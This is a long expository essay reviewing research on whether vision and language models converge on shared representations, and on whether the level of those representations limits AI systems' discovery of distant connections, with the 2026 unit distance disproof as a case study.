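Huh and colleagues compared language and image models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, measuring how much the models agreed on each item's $k = 10$ nearest neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image models, and better image models agreed more with language models. Language models that agreed more with the image encoder DINOv2 also did better on questions about common sense and mathematics.

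The highest scores were about 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. That is about 16 times what chance would give, but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

### Searching among millions of pictures

In a collection of only 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbour may have little in common with the picture, so two models can agree on it simply because there is nothing better to choose. Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 items as starting points but searched for each item's neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. In a collection that large, an image model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with one about the same make of car, so the models disagree even though both choices are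 reasonable.

Between DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter language model, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. Pairs of models for the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure alone doesn't explain the drop. The researchers found a similar decline between text and video and between text and sound, though they tested only 100,000 items.

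The score stayed stable when $k$ was 1% of the collection. For 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours each, which is closer to a broad subject area than to a set of similar pictures. The choice of $k$ also affected whether stronger language models agreed more with DINOv2. With a million items, they did when $k$ was 1% of the collection but not when $k$ was 10.

A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours among 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so an overlap below 1% shows only partial agreement, not convergence, even though it far exceeds chance.

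Short web captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which could also lower the score. To test this, the researchers used Google's Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They compared the models by RSA over all the pictures. Image models from different families scored about 0.82 with each other. Agreement between image and text models reached 51% to 58% of the level for pairs of image models and stopped improving once captions had 100 to 250 words, so missing detail explains only part of the gap.

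Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. When they kept only the three directions along which each model's activations varied most, agreement between image and text models was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they added the remaining directions. Another of their results fits this conclusion less well. Within a single class, where only fine differences remain, agreement reached 77% to 85% of the level for image models, a smaller shortfall than for all the pictures. The disagreement therefore does not lie only in the finest details.

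They also checked the trend on 55 language models, including newer ones. On tests of scientific, mathematical and logical reasoning and of general knowledge, the stronger recent models did not agree more closely with DINOv2, contrary to the earlier trend. The line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than their average did. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

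### Wide and deep models score higher by chance

Huh and colleagues also reported convergence by measures that compare whole arrangements instead of neighbours. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two models' activations for the same items, with the average subtracted from each column, then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

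where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated models score above 0 on CKA. If $X$ and $Y$ contain independent random numbers, with $n$ items and $d$ numbers per activation, CKA is about $d/(n + d)$. With 1,024 items and 4,096 numbers per activation, that is 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation should be smaller, but it still grows with model width.

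Depth can also inflate similarity scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 layer pairs and two 40-layer models give 1,600, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise together without any convergence.

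Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Do this many times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
3. Rescale the real score $s$ to $\max\big(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\big)$.

A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25.

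They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. The table shows how strongly each measure of agreement correlated with the language models' ability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

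The neighbour score barely changes because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours $k$ and the number of items $n$, but not on width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the chance level is only about 0.01. The models also matched on which items were close together but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are well above zero, so the correction weakens the case for convergence on the whole arrangement but does not refute it.

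Koepke and colleagues note that the word "local" needs care. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, which is the coarse scale at which their own scores stayed stable. The agreement that remains after the correction may be on broad categories. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains such conflicts by ordering the criteria for agreement from weak to strict. Under the hypothesis of a common representation, networks agree by the strictest criterion, but the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, one of the weaker criteria.

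### Cleaner captions and newer models

Herbst and colleagues re-examined whether stronger language models agree more with image models. Using four sets of captions, they compared 21 generative language models with DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. They measured the language models' ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Captions | Correlation between ability and agreement | p-value |
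|---|---|---|
| CC3M: short, machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia: short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI: long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, summarised to about 10% of the length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

They conclude that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Caption length alone does not explain the trend, because the correlation barely fell when they shortened the captions. But with only 21 models, a correlation of 0.46 is hard to distinguish from 0.66, so the evidence that the trend exists on DOCCI is stronger than the evidence that it is weaker on Wikipedia.

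The trend also depended on how ability was tested. On DOCCI, the correlation was 0.73 for science questions but not significant for mathematics problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that alignment is more closely related to knowledge about the world, which pictures and text both record, than to mathematical reasoning.

This addresses Koepke and colleagues' point about newer models but not their point about scale, because Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and ten neighbours. With the best captions, image and text models share about 30% of their neighbours, well below the roughly 50% shared by two models of the same modality.

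### J-space

The scores so far compare how models arrange their inputs. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that such evidence cannot establish what a model represents. They draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If dogs usually cause an internal state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too, the correlation alone does not settle whether the state stands for "dog" or for "dog or badly lit horse". Many philosophers look instead at how the rest of the system uses the state.

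Wes Gurnee and colleagues presented the Jacobian lens, a way to examine part of that use, in a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models. Murphy and Brostow use it to compare models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026). The lens relies on the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next word $t$ by the dot product of the final activation with a fixed vector for that word, $u_t$.

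The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in that layer's activation changes slightly. The lens adds up the effects on the current position and all later ones, and averages them over many texts. If the result for layer $\ell$ is $J_\ell$, the vector for word $t$ at that layer is

$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t.$$

This is the direction in which a small push most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, now or later. In an invented example with two numbers per activation,

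$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding 0.1 to the second number at layer $\ell$ changes the final activation by (0.05, 0.2), which raises the score for "dog" by 0.25. The second entry of $v_{\text{dog}}$ is 2.5, which predicts the same increase, since 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

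Murphy and Brostow call the arrangement of these vectors for all words the model's J-space. Gurnee and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for weighted sums of the vectors with no negative weights. Either way, each vector has a word as its label, so one can compare two models word by word.

Murphy and Brostow measured how similarly the J-spaces of 23 language models from five families arrange 1,456 words, using a version of CKA that removes the inflation caused by small samples. The average score for models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end. The word vectors $u_t$ alone gave 0.64, and models with trained word vectors but random layers gave 0.57. The trained layers therefore add to the agreement, though much of it is already present in the output word vectors.

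They then fitted a rotation from one model's J-space to another's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. If the rotation works, pushing the second model with the first model's rotated vector for "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburettor", as the second model's own vector would. In late layers, the rotated vectors' effects on other words had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the model's own vectors. An unrestricted linear map did only slightly better, at 0.78.

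### Moving an elephant from text to pictures

The same method works between language and vision. Murphy and Brostow took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text, and mapped it into Qwen3-VL 2B, a vision-language model, using a rotation fitted on other words. When they added the result to the model's activations for a photograph of a dog, the model's answer changed to an elephant. When a picture showed a dog on each side, they could change the answer for one side only. Over 24 pairs of objects and four source models, this succeeded on 92% of tests. Qwen3-VL's own vector succeeded on all of them, and without steering the new object appeared in the answer less than 0.1% of the time.

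However, with the push, the model still named the new object for 38% of photographs of unrelated objects and 26% of plain grey images. Part of the effect is therefore a bias towards that answer rather than a change in what the model detects.

Qwen3-VL learned from pictures with captions, so its agreement with a text model might come from that training. To rule this out, the researchers tested 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes without ever processing text. A rotated word vector from a language model multiplied the odds of the corresponding class by about 20. Vectors from the classifiers also made language models more likely to produce the class name. All 437 pairs of models showed an effect in both directions.

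In log-odds, the effect was 23% as large as that of a model's own vectors in the classifiers and 20% as large in the language models. In the classifiers, about two-thirds of the rise in a class's score also appeared in related classes, so the vector carried something like "large mammal" more reliably than "elephant". The target class's score rose more than that of any close relative in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

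The classifiers had not seen text, but people had chosen and named the 1,000 classes they had to learn. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without labels, and Murphy and Brostow found that adding a simple classifier on top of them did not produce J-spaces that agreed with those of language models, even though the neighbour scores show that the two models' activations do agree with language models' activations. The J-space result may therefore reflect a vocabulary of categories that people built into both kinds of training, rather than something any sufficiently capable network would learn from pictures alone.

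### Untrained networks that agree

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, doubt that agreement between networks is a sign of understanding. They used CKA and a mutual nearest-neighbour score to compare 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They also tested networks with the same designs but random weights, a baseline that most studies leave out. These untrained networks agreed with each other more than the trained ones did, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on CKA and 0.592 against 0.435 on the neighbour score.

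Usama and Chang infer that much of the agreement comes from the shared design of transformers and that training drives models apart. A random network's activations still reflect its input, so two random networks can agree that similar prompts are similar without having learned anything. But the CKA scores lack the correction of Gröger and colleagues, and raw CKA is most inflated when, as here, there are only a few hundred problems and thousands of numbers per activation. This inflation affects the neighbour score less, which makes the finding harder to dismiss. The finding covers only language models, and a random image network and a random text network would have no shared input to reflect.

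The researchers also found that agreement was higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). If networks converge because they model reality correctly, agreement should be higher on the easier problems, as it was in mathematics (0.89 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones). They suggest that a mathematics problem has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they have not tested this.

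Agreement also depended on the stage of processing, averaging 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly and 0.274 in the layers after. Models seem to take in a question in similar ways but differ in how they produce the answer.

The last experiment tested whether information that models share affects their answers. A probe trained on one model to predict whether its answer would be correct was 66% accurate on others. Always guessing the more common outcome would score 62.9%, so little information carried over. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers on the five problems that every model solved, and 5.5% in a larger sample. Because the probe found so little shared information, the small effect of removing those directions is weak evidence about shared representations in general.

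Murphy and Brostow's steering experiments suggest the opposite, since a vector from one model can change another's output in late layers as well as middle ones. But the two studies examine different information, and a direction for "elephant" can be shared and effective even if a direction for "this answer is correct" is neither.

### Matching things and matching relations

In all of these comparisons, a correct match pairs two representations of the same thing. The word "dog" should match a photograph of a dog, and a vector for "elephant" succeeds if a vision model identifies an elephant. An analogy matches different things by their roles. The army corresponds to the rays because of what each does to its target, although they look nothing alike and rarely appear in the same text.

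Two models could therefore agree perfectly and still miss the analogy. Suppose both place the fortress among castles and city walls, and the tumour among cysts and other growths. Their mutual nearest-neighbour score could be 1 for every $k$ even if neither model connected the fortress with the tumour.

Vectors show the difference more exactly. Matching the same thing across two models requires a rotation $R$ such that

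$$R\,f_{\text{text}}(\text{dog}) \approx f_{\text{image}}(\text{dog}).$$

One simple form of analogy requires a parallel step within a single space:

$$f(\text{fortress}) - f(\text{army}) \approx f(\text{tumour}) - f(\text{rays}).$$

If a text model has these parallel steps, an image model that differs from it only by a rotation will have them too, but aligning the text model with another model will not create steps it lacks.

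None of these convergence studies tests whether models match different things by their relations. Schnaus and colleagues come closest in method, because they match pictures to class names using only the distances between items, but they count a match as correct when a picture of a cat gets the name "cat". Minegishi and colleagues did ask models to match different shapes by a shared pattern, but only between pictures and within one model at a time.

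Murphy and Brostow suggest that a rotation may be enough because models recover the same relations among concepts, but they leave testing this to future work. Even if they are right, it would show that "dog" is related to "elephant" in the same way in text and in pictures, not that the army is related to the fortress as the rays are to the tumour. To test the second claim, a researcher could extract a vector for a relation such as "surrounds" from sentences about armies and rotate it into a vision-language model. If the relation carried over, the model should favour pictures in which one thing surrounds another, including things that have nothing to do with war.

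## Whether the level of representation limits the discovery of distant links

A network could represent "surrounds" in the same way for armies and for tissue and still fail to retrieve the fortress story when it processes the tumour problem. Dwarkesh Patel has asked about this last step. *Dwarkesh's Question*, an early 2025 post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, quoted Patel asking a scientist why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. Cowen had joked in 2023 that models had made such connections but nobody had asked for them. By 2025 he was less sure, and Patel had heard no good answers.

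Patel's premise went out of date in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled a famous geometry problem with tools from algebraic number theory. It is still unclear what held earlier models back, and whether it had much to do with how abstractly they represented concepts.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Patel's medical example resembles a discovery from 1986. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two largely separate groups of medical papers. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold, reported that patients often had unusually viscous blood. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous. Nobody had connected the two findings until Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small clinical trial in 1989 found that it helped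 some of them.

Discoveries of this kind need less abstraction than the radiation problem. Both groups of papers used the word "viscosity", so a search for shared terms could have found the link, and Swanson later helped to write software that worked roughly this way. The stories of the fortress and the tumour share no such word. A model that misses the fish oil link has probably failed to bring two facts together, because its concept of viscosity would have to be very narrow to differ between the two groups of papers. The same failure could explain why a model misses the link between the fortress and the tumour, but so could concepts that are too narrow.

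### A search through five billion pairs

The experiments on open models give some support to the idea that narrow concepts keep models from seeing distant links, since short abstract descriptions made far analogies between stories easier to find. But those experiments usually presented both stories together, whereas in Patel's question nobody tells the model which two things to compare.

The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, suggests that models lack any process for making comparisons between distant concepts. People's minds keep working when they have no task, and sometimes produce an idea about something they had not been thinking about. A chatbot computes only in response to a prompt. Its weights also stay fixed after training, so it cannot learn from its earlier thoughts.

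Gwern proposes a loop that would run in the background:

1. Draw two random items from a store of facts or concepts.
2. Have a model look for connections that are not obvious. The suggested prompt asks, among other things, whether the two "represent a similar problem or solution in different domains".
3. Have another model score each idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the good ideas to the store, where later draws can combine them with other items.

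Some arithmetic shows how expensive this could be. With 100,000 concepts, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 99{,}999}{2} \approx 5 \text{ billion}.$$

If the model writes 1,000 tokens about each pair, the total is 5 trillion tokens, or $5 million at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. There are about 167 trillion sets of three concepts, which would cost over 30,000 times as much. Gwern argues that the loop need not search these sets directly, because a useful pair becomes a new item that can combine with a third concept.

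Gwern guesses that daydreaming could make a model up to 20 times more expensive to use and doubts that many users would pay that for an occasional insight. Restricting the search to closely related concepts would save money, but the most valuable links may be the ones that seem least likely in advance.

Starting with a particular problem costs much less. Comparing one problem with 100,000 concepts takes 100,000 comparisons instead of 5 billion, and would cost about $100 under the same assumptions. In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, the software engineer Goedecke describes building a version of Gwern's loop. Models given two random ideas tended to connect them vaguely. For fungal networks and touch screens, they might suggest screens that use "the networked nature of mycelium", without explaining what that would mean. Results improved when he gave the system a specific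 problem and restricted the ideas to mechanisms.

Random facts were also surprisingly hard to get from a model. When asked repeatedly for a concrete fact, it gave the same few, so Goedecke asked for lists of twenty facts about one discipline after another and combined them by hand. His prototype found a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising, but he did not count how many pairs of facts it took to find them.

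The level of representation affects how much computation such a search takes. If the activation for "tumour treatment" had a strong component along a direction for "many weak forces that converge", a program could look up other concepts with the same component, without writing about the other 99,998. With narrower concepts, the model would have to work out each pair in words. A lack of search can therefore be a lack of abstraction, and a model with better representations would need less daydreaming.

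A discussion on Kavya's page on an online forum raises another obstacle. A model can learn that A leads to B and that B leads to C and store these as separate facts, but it can combine them only when both are active at once, and it will not remember next time that A leads to C. A question about Raynaud's syndrome would have to activate the fact about fish oil without mentioning fish, which could fail even if the model's representation of "viscosity" were perfectly abstract.

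### Which links to keep

Generating more links helps only if someone can tell the good ones from the bad. Gwern assumes that judging an idea is easier than having it, as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to invent one. But useful links are so rare that most of the links even a good judge approves will be bad.

Suppose that 500 of the 5 billion pairs contain something valuable. A critic that approves 90% of the good pairs and only 0.1% of the bad ones would pass 450 good pairs and about 5 million bad ones, so only about one approved pair in 11,000 would be valuable. If a researcher instead starts with one problem, and only one of the 100,000 concepts would help, the same critic would pass about 100 wrong suggestions along with the right one, which is few enough for an expert to read them all.

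Goedecke also often could not tell whether his system's ideas were good when they were in fields he did not know. When he gave it a problem he knew well, the valuable ideas were obvious.

Mathematics offers a better check, because a reader can tell whether a proof is correct by following every step. But checking also makes it harder to decide how much credit the model deserves. Goedecke's *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* compares systems that combine a model with an automatic checker to a random number generator attached to a test for primes. Such a system finds primes even though the generator produces numbers without regard to whether they are prime.

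He also considers the idea that discoveries depend on physical experiments, which models could not carry out. He objects that mathematics requires no experiments, yet models had produced no interesting mathematics either. That objection no longer holds. The lack of experiments may well matter in medicine, where someone still had to test whether fish oil works.

The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, has called for models to compare pairs of distant fields, look for conflicts between them and replace the views of both with more consistent ones. One reader replied that the most productive borrowings began when a tool from one field almost worked on a problem in another and someone had to adapt it. Checking for conflicts would miss such cases, and so might a critic that scores an idea on how coherent it already is.

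### Hinton's compression argument

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects the opposite of what Patel observed. In an interview with Steven Bartlett, which The Singju Post transcribed, he recalls asking GPT-4, which could not search the web at the time, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that the energy and time scales are very different, but that a heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter and a bomb generates neutrons faster as it produces more of them, so both are chain reactions.

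Hinton believes GPT-4 worked out this analogy during training because it had to save space. By his figures, such a model has about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, yet it has to store thousands of times as much knowledge as a person. It can do so efficiently by encoding the idea of a chain reaction once, along with how each case differs. He concludes that models will see many analogies that people have missed and will be more creative as a result.

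The saving depends on how many cases share the structure. Suppose that describing a chain reaction takes 1,000 bits, the details of each case take 200, and each reference to the shared description takes 10.

| Number of chain reactions | Each stored separately | Shared description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 bits | 1,210 bits |
| 2 | 2,400 bits | 1,420 bits |
| 20 | 24,000 bits | 5,200 bits |

Sharing saves space from the second case onward in this example, but training does not directly reward saving space. It rewards better predictions averaged over all the text, so encoding a structure well helps if it appears in thousands of passages but hardly changes the average if it only links two obscure papers. Links that would count as discoveries are likely to be of the second kind, since nobody has written about them.

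Li and Webb's smallest network learned variables immediately, apparently because it had too little room for a shortcut, which fits Hinton's argument. Elhelo and colleagues found separate stores of the same fact for different question formats, which does not fit, because a network under strong pressure to save space should avoid such duplication.

GPT-4's answer is also weak evidence that it had found the analogy during training. The question named both the compost heap and the bomb and stated that they were alike, so the model could have worked out the analogy while answering. In 2023 Hinton described a similar case in On the Media's *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. Asked to describe losing a sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence, ChatGPT wrote that socks receive their inalienable rights from their manufacturer. Replacing the Creator with the manufacturer is a good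 mapping, but the prompt had again supplied both domains. Like the participants who received Gick and Holyoak's hint, the model did not have to retrieve anything from a distant field unprompted.

### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

Apparent counterexamples to Patel's claim soon appeared in mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and the executive withdrew the claim.

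These finds were useful because a paper may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős or using the same terms. The model had to recognise that two descriptions referred to the same question, which takes some abstraction from wording. But the connection between problem and solution was already in print.

### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when there are $n$ points in the plane. A row of points gives $n - 1$ pairs and a square grid about $2n$. Erdős found a better arrangement, which gives

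$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $C$. Because $\log\log n$ grows without limit, the exponent sinks towards 1. He conjectured that nobody could do substantially better, so that the exponent would always approach 1 for large $n$.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. For some fixed $\delta > 0$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many values of $n$. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The Decoder reports that he described the gain as roughly one percent for each doubling of the number of points. With each doubling, the average number of partners per point grows by a factor of $2^{0.014} \approx 1.01$. The best known upper limit, from 1984, is still about $n^{4/3}$.

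The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), which also includes their individual comments.

### From grids to number fields

Erdős's arrangement already involves number theory. On an ordinary square grid, 16 steps have length $\sqrt{65}$, such as 4 across and 7 up, or 8 across and 1 down. If the grid shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$, each of these steps has length one, so a point away from the edge has 16 other points at distance one instead of 4.

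To find lengths that many steps share, treat the step "4 across, 7 up" as the number $4 + 7i$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. Numbers of this form, with whole-number parts, are the Gaussian integers. Some primes that cannot be divided among ordinary whole numbers break into two factors here:

$$5 = (2+i)(2-i), \qquad 13 = (3+2i)(3-2i).$$

Taking one factor of 5 and one factor of 13 always gives a number of length $\sqrt{65}$:

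$$(2+i)(3+2i) = 4 + 7i, \qquad (2+i)(3-2i) = 8 - i.$$

Two choices for each prime and four quarter-turns of every result give 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 steps. Including the prime 17 gives 32 steps of length $\sqrt{1105}$. Each new prime doubles the number of steps but also makes them longer, and they still have to fit inside the grid. The available primes keep getting larger, so Erdős's exponent falls back towards 1.

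The new proof uses the same primes throughout and changes the number system instead. A number field extends the fractions by adding numbers such as $i$ or $\sqrt{5}$, and its degree measures how much has been added. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2. In a well-chosen field of degree $2f$, a single prime such as 101 breaks into $f$ pairs of factors, so it gives $f$ independent choices instead of one. The number of steps of length one therefore grows exponentially with $f$.

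The rest of the construction turns these numbers into points in the plane. The whole numbers of such a field form a grid in a space of $f$ complex coordinates, each of which is a plane. The proof takes the grid points inside a box and keeps only one coordinate of each. It uses a type of field in which a number with length one in one coordinate has length one in all of them, so a unit step never leads far out of the box.

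Let $A^f$ be an upper limit on the number of points and $B^f$ a lower limit on the number of pairs. If $B$ is larger than $A$, the number of pairs is at least

$$n^{\log B / \log A},$$

and this exponent does not change as $f$ grows. With invented values of $A = 100$ and $B = 110$, it is about 1.02. In the version by Alon and colleagues, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, but any fixed excess disproves the conjecture.

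Fields of higher degree would normally spoil this, because their grids are thinner and fewer points fit in the box. The proof needs an infinite sequence of fields in which the thinning per coordinate stays below a fixed limit and some fixed prime, such as 101, splits completely in every field. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to construct sequences with the first property, and later work added the second.

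### How distant the link was

OpenAI calls the ideas from number theory unexpected. The mathematicians agree that the result was surprising, but they differ about how distant those ideas were from the problem. Sawin explains that people had missed the result because the obvious way to extend Erdős's construction is to choose one larger field and let the point set grow. Every such field gives the same bound Erdős had, so a mathematician who tried several would have no reason to try an infinite sequence of fields.

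Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields of bounded degree. He considered letting the degree increase but thought the idea too daunting to pursue. At least one mathematician had therefore already connected the two areas of mathematics, but he stopped before finding the version of the idea that works.

According to Bloom, a human would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough class field theory (the branch of number theory that supplies the sequences) to finish. He calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's and notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Arul Shankar is more impressed and takes the proof as evidence that models can have "original ingenious ideas".

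The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers estimates the difficulty by asking how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. He suggests these:

- Look for a counterexample.
- Take the best known construction and generalise it.
- Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded.

Sawin thought the last of these would help greatly, though it might not make the rest routine. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for the 2015 proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, which brought several surprising ideas to a related Erdős problem.

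The first two hints would apply to many problems, and neither mentions another area of mathematics. Someone who follows them goes from a grid to the Gaussian integers, then to other number fields, and then from one field to a sequence of fields. Each step connects closely related ideas, although the last idea is far from the first. A model with fairly narrow concepts could follow such a chain if it kept going long enough, so the distance between discrete geometry and class field theory does not show how abstract the model's concepts were.

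One part of the proof applies a known strategy to a new purpose. In 2007, Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published an argument that sorts certain products of prime factors into a limited number of classes, finds two in the same class, and divides one by the other. They needed a single number with a denominator of a precise size to bound part of a field's structure. The new proof uses the same strategy to produce many numbers of length one, and the size of the denominator hardly matters. The two arguments match only at this general level of description. This fits the idea that a suitable level of description makes a match visible, but the description here comes from mathematicians. The published proof did not cite all the related work, and Melanie Matchett Wood points out that a missing citation doesn't show that a model found an idea independently.

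Wood also thinks that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one, but nobody had a reason to assemble them. In her view, the model's advantage was that someone had set it to work on the problem and it had the relevant knowledge from both fields.

### Simpler proofs in October 2026

In early October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of further proofs. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one of them, if correct, shows that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of the functions used to study primes. Number theorists such as Andrew Granville had tried for decades to rule them out. Another proof in the set, of the generalised quasi-Riemann hypothesis, implies the same result.

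Within weeks, mathematicians were posting shorter proofs about the zeros. Ben Green of Oxford obtained a much admired one in conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the argument to three pages by looking for more elementary, classical methods.

If that version is correct, specialists already had most of the tools they needed but lacked a way to combine them. This counts against the idea that discovery always needs new concepts. But the problem and the classical tools both belong to number theory, so the case provides less evidence about links between distant fields than the unit distance proof does.

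### What the proofs reveal about representations

The unit distance result refutes the claim that language models cannot make a new connection that leads to a discovery. It also weakens the suggestion that fixed weights prevent such discoveries, since the model produced the mathematics of the proof in one attempt. The result does not show how the model represented grids or number fields. OpenAI has published the proof and an abridged chain of thought (the text the model wrote while working on the problem), but no study of the model's activations.

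In one passage of its chain of thought, the model wrote that the best arrangements can always consist of algebraic numbers, though perhaps of enormous degree. It then suggested that this degree might be a source of counterexamples and concluded, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar, who read the text, reports that the model spent most of its effort on constructing counterexamples. It went through ideas from many areas quickly and became methodical once it reached the crucial one.

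This fits at least three accounts of the interior:

- The network had a shared representation of grids and rings of algebraic integers, which made number fields come to mind.
- It had no such representation, and writing out the relation made the link, much as stating the relation in words helped small transformers with analogies between separate groups of words.
- It tried many areas of mathematics almost at random, and the check that proofs allow let it recognise the one that worked.

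We can't decide between them by reading a chain of thought, because a sentence that mentions number fields does not show what caused the model to write it. Gowers raises the possibility that a lot of "actual thought" goes on behind each written step.

The earlier lack of discoveries is equally weak evidence about representations. Before 2025 few people had asked models to work on one open problem for a long time, so we would expect no discoveries even from a model with ideal concepts. The successes are also a selected sample. Daniel Litt notes that the best autonomous results come from running models through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, and Wood adds that the published proof does not show how often models have claimed a proof and been wrong. Without the number of failures, nobody can calculate how efficiently a model finds distant links, which is what better representations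 should improve.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations predict different responses to help, so a researcher could test them by giving a model problems whose solutions lie in another field, with one kind of help at a time.

| Change to the test | Concepts too narrow | Links never searched for | No reliable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the other field in the prompt | Little improvement | Large improvement | Some improvement, because there are fewer candidates to judge |
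| Generate many more candidate links | Little improvement | Large improvement | More right links, hidden among more wrong ones |
| Let an expert choose among the candidates | Little improvement | Little improvement | Large improvement |
| Train a probe in one field and test it in the other | Near chance | Above chance | Above chance |

The results would be less clear than the predictions. A model with narrow concepts might do better once it can describe both fields in writing, so researchers should run the first test with and without step-by-step reasoning. They should also record whether the right link is among the candidates before the critic ranks them. If it appears in 200 of 1,000 problems but the critic ranks it first in only 10, the critic is the larger problem.

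A researcher could give Gowers's hints for the unit distance problem, one at a time, to older models that had no access to the proof, and count how many each model needs. If "look for a counterexample" is enough, the model had the necessary concepts and was working in the wrong direction. If a model still fails when told to use number fields of increasing degree, it lacks either the concept or the skill to carry out the argument. Asking it to prove each lemma separately would test that skill.

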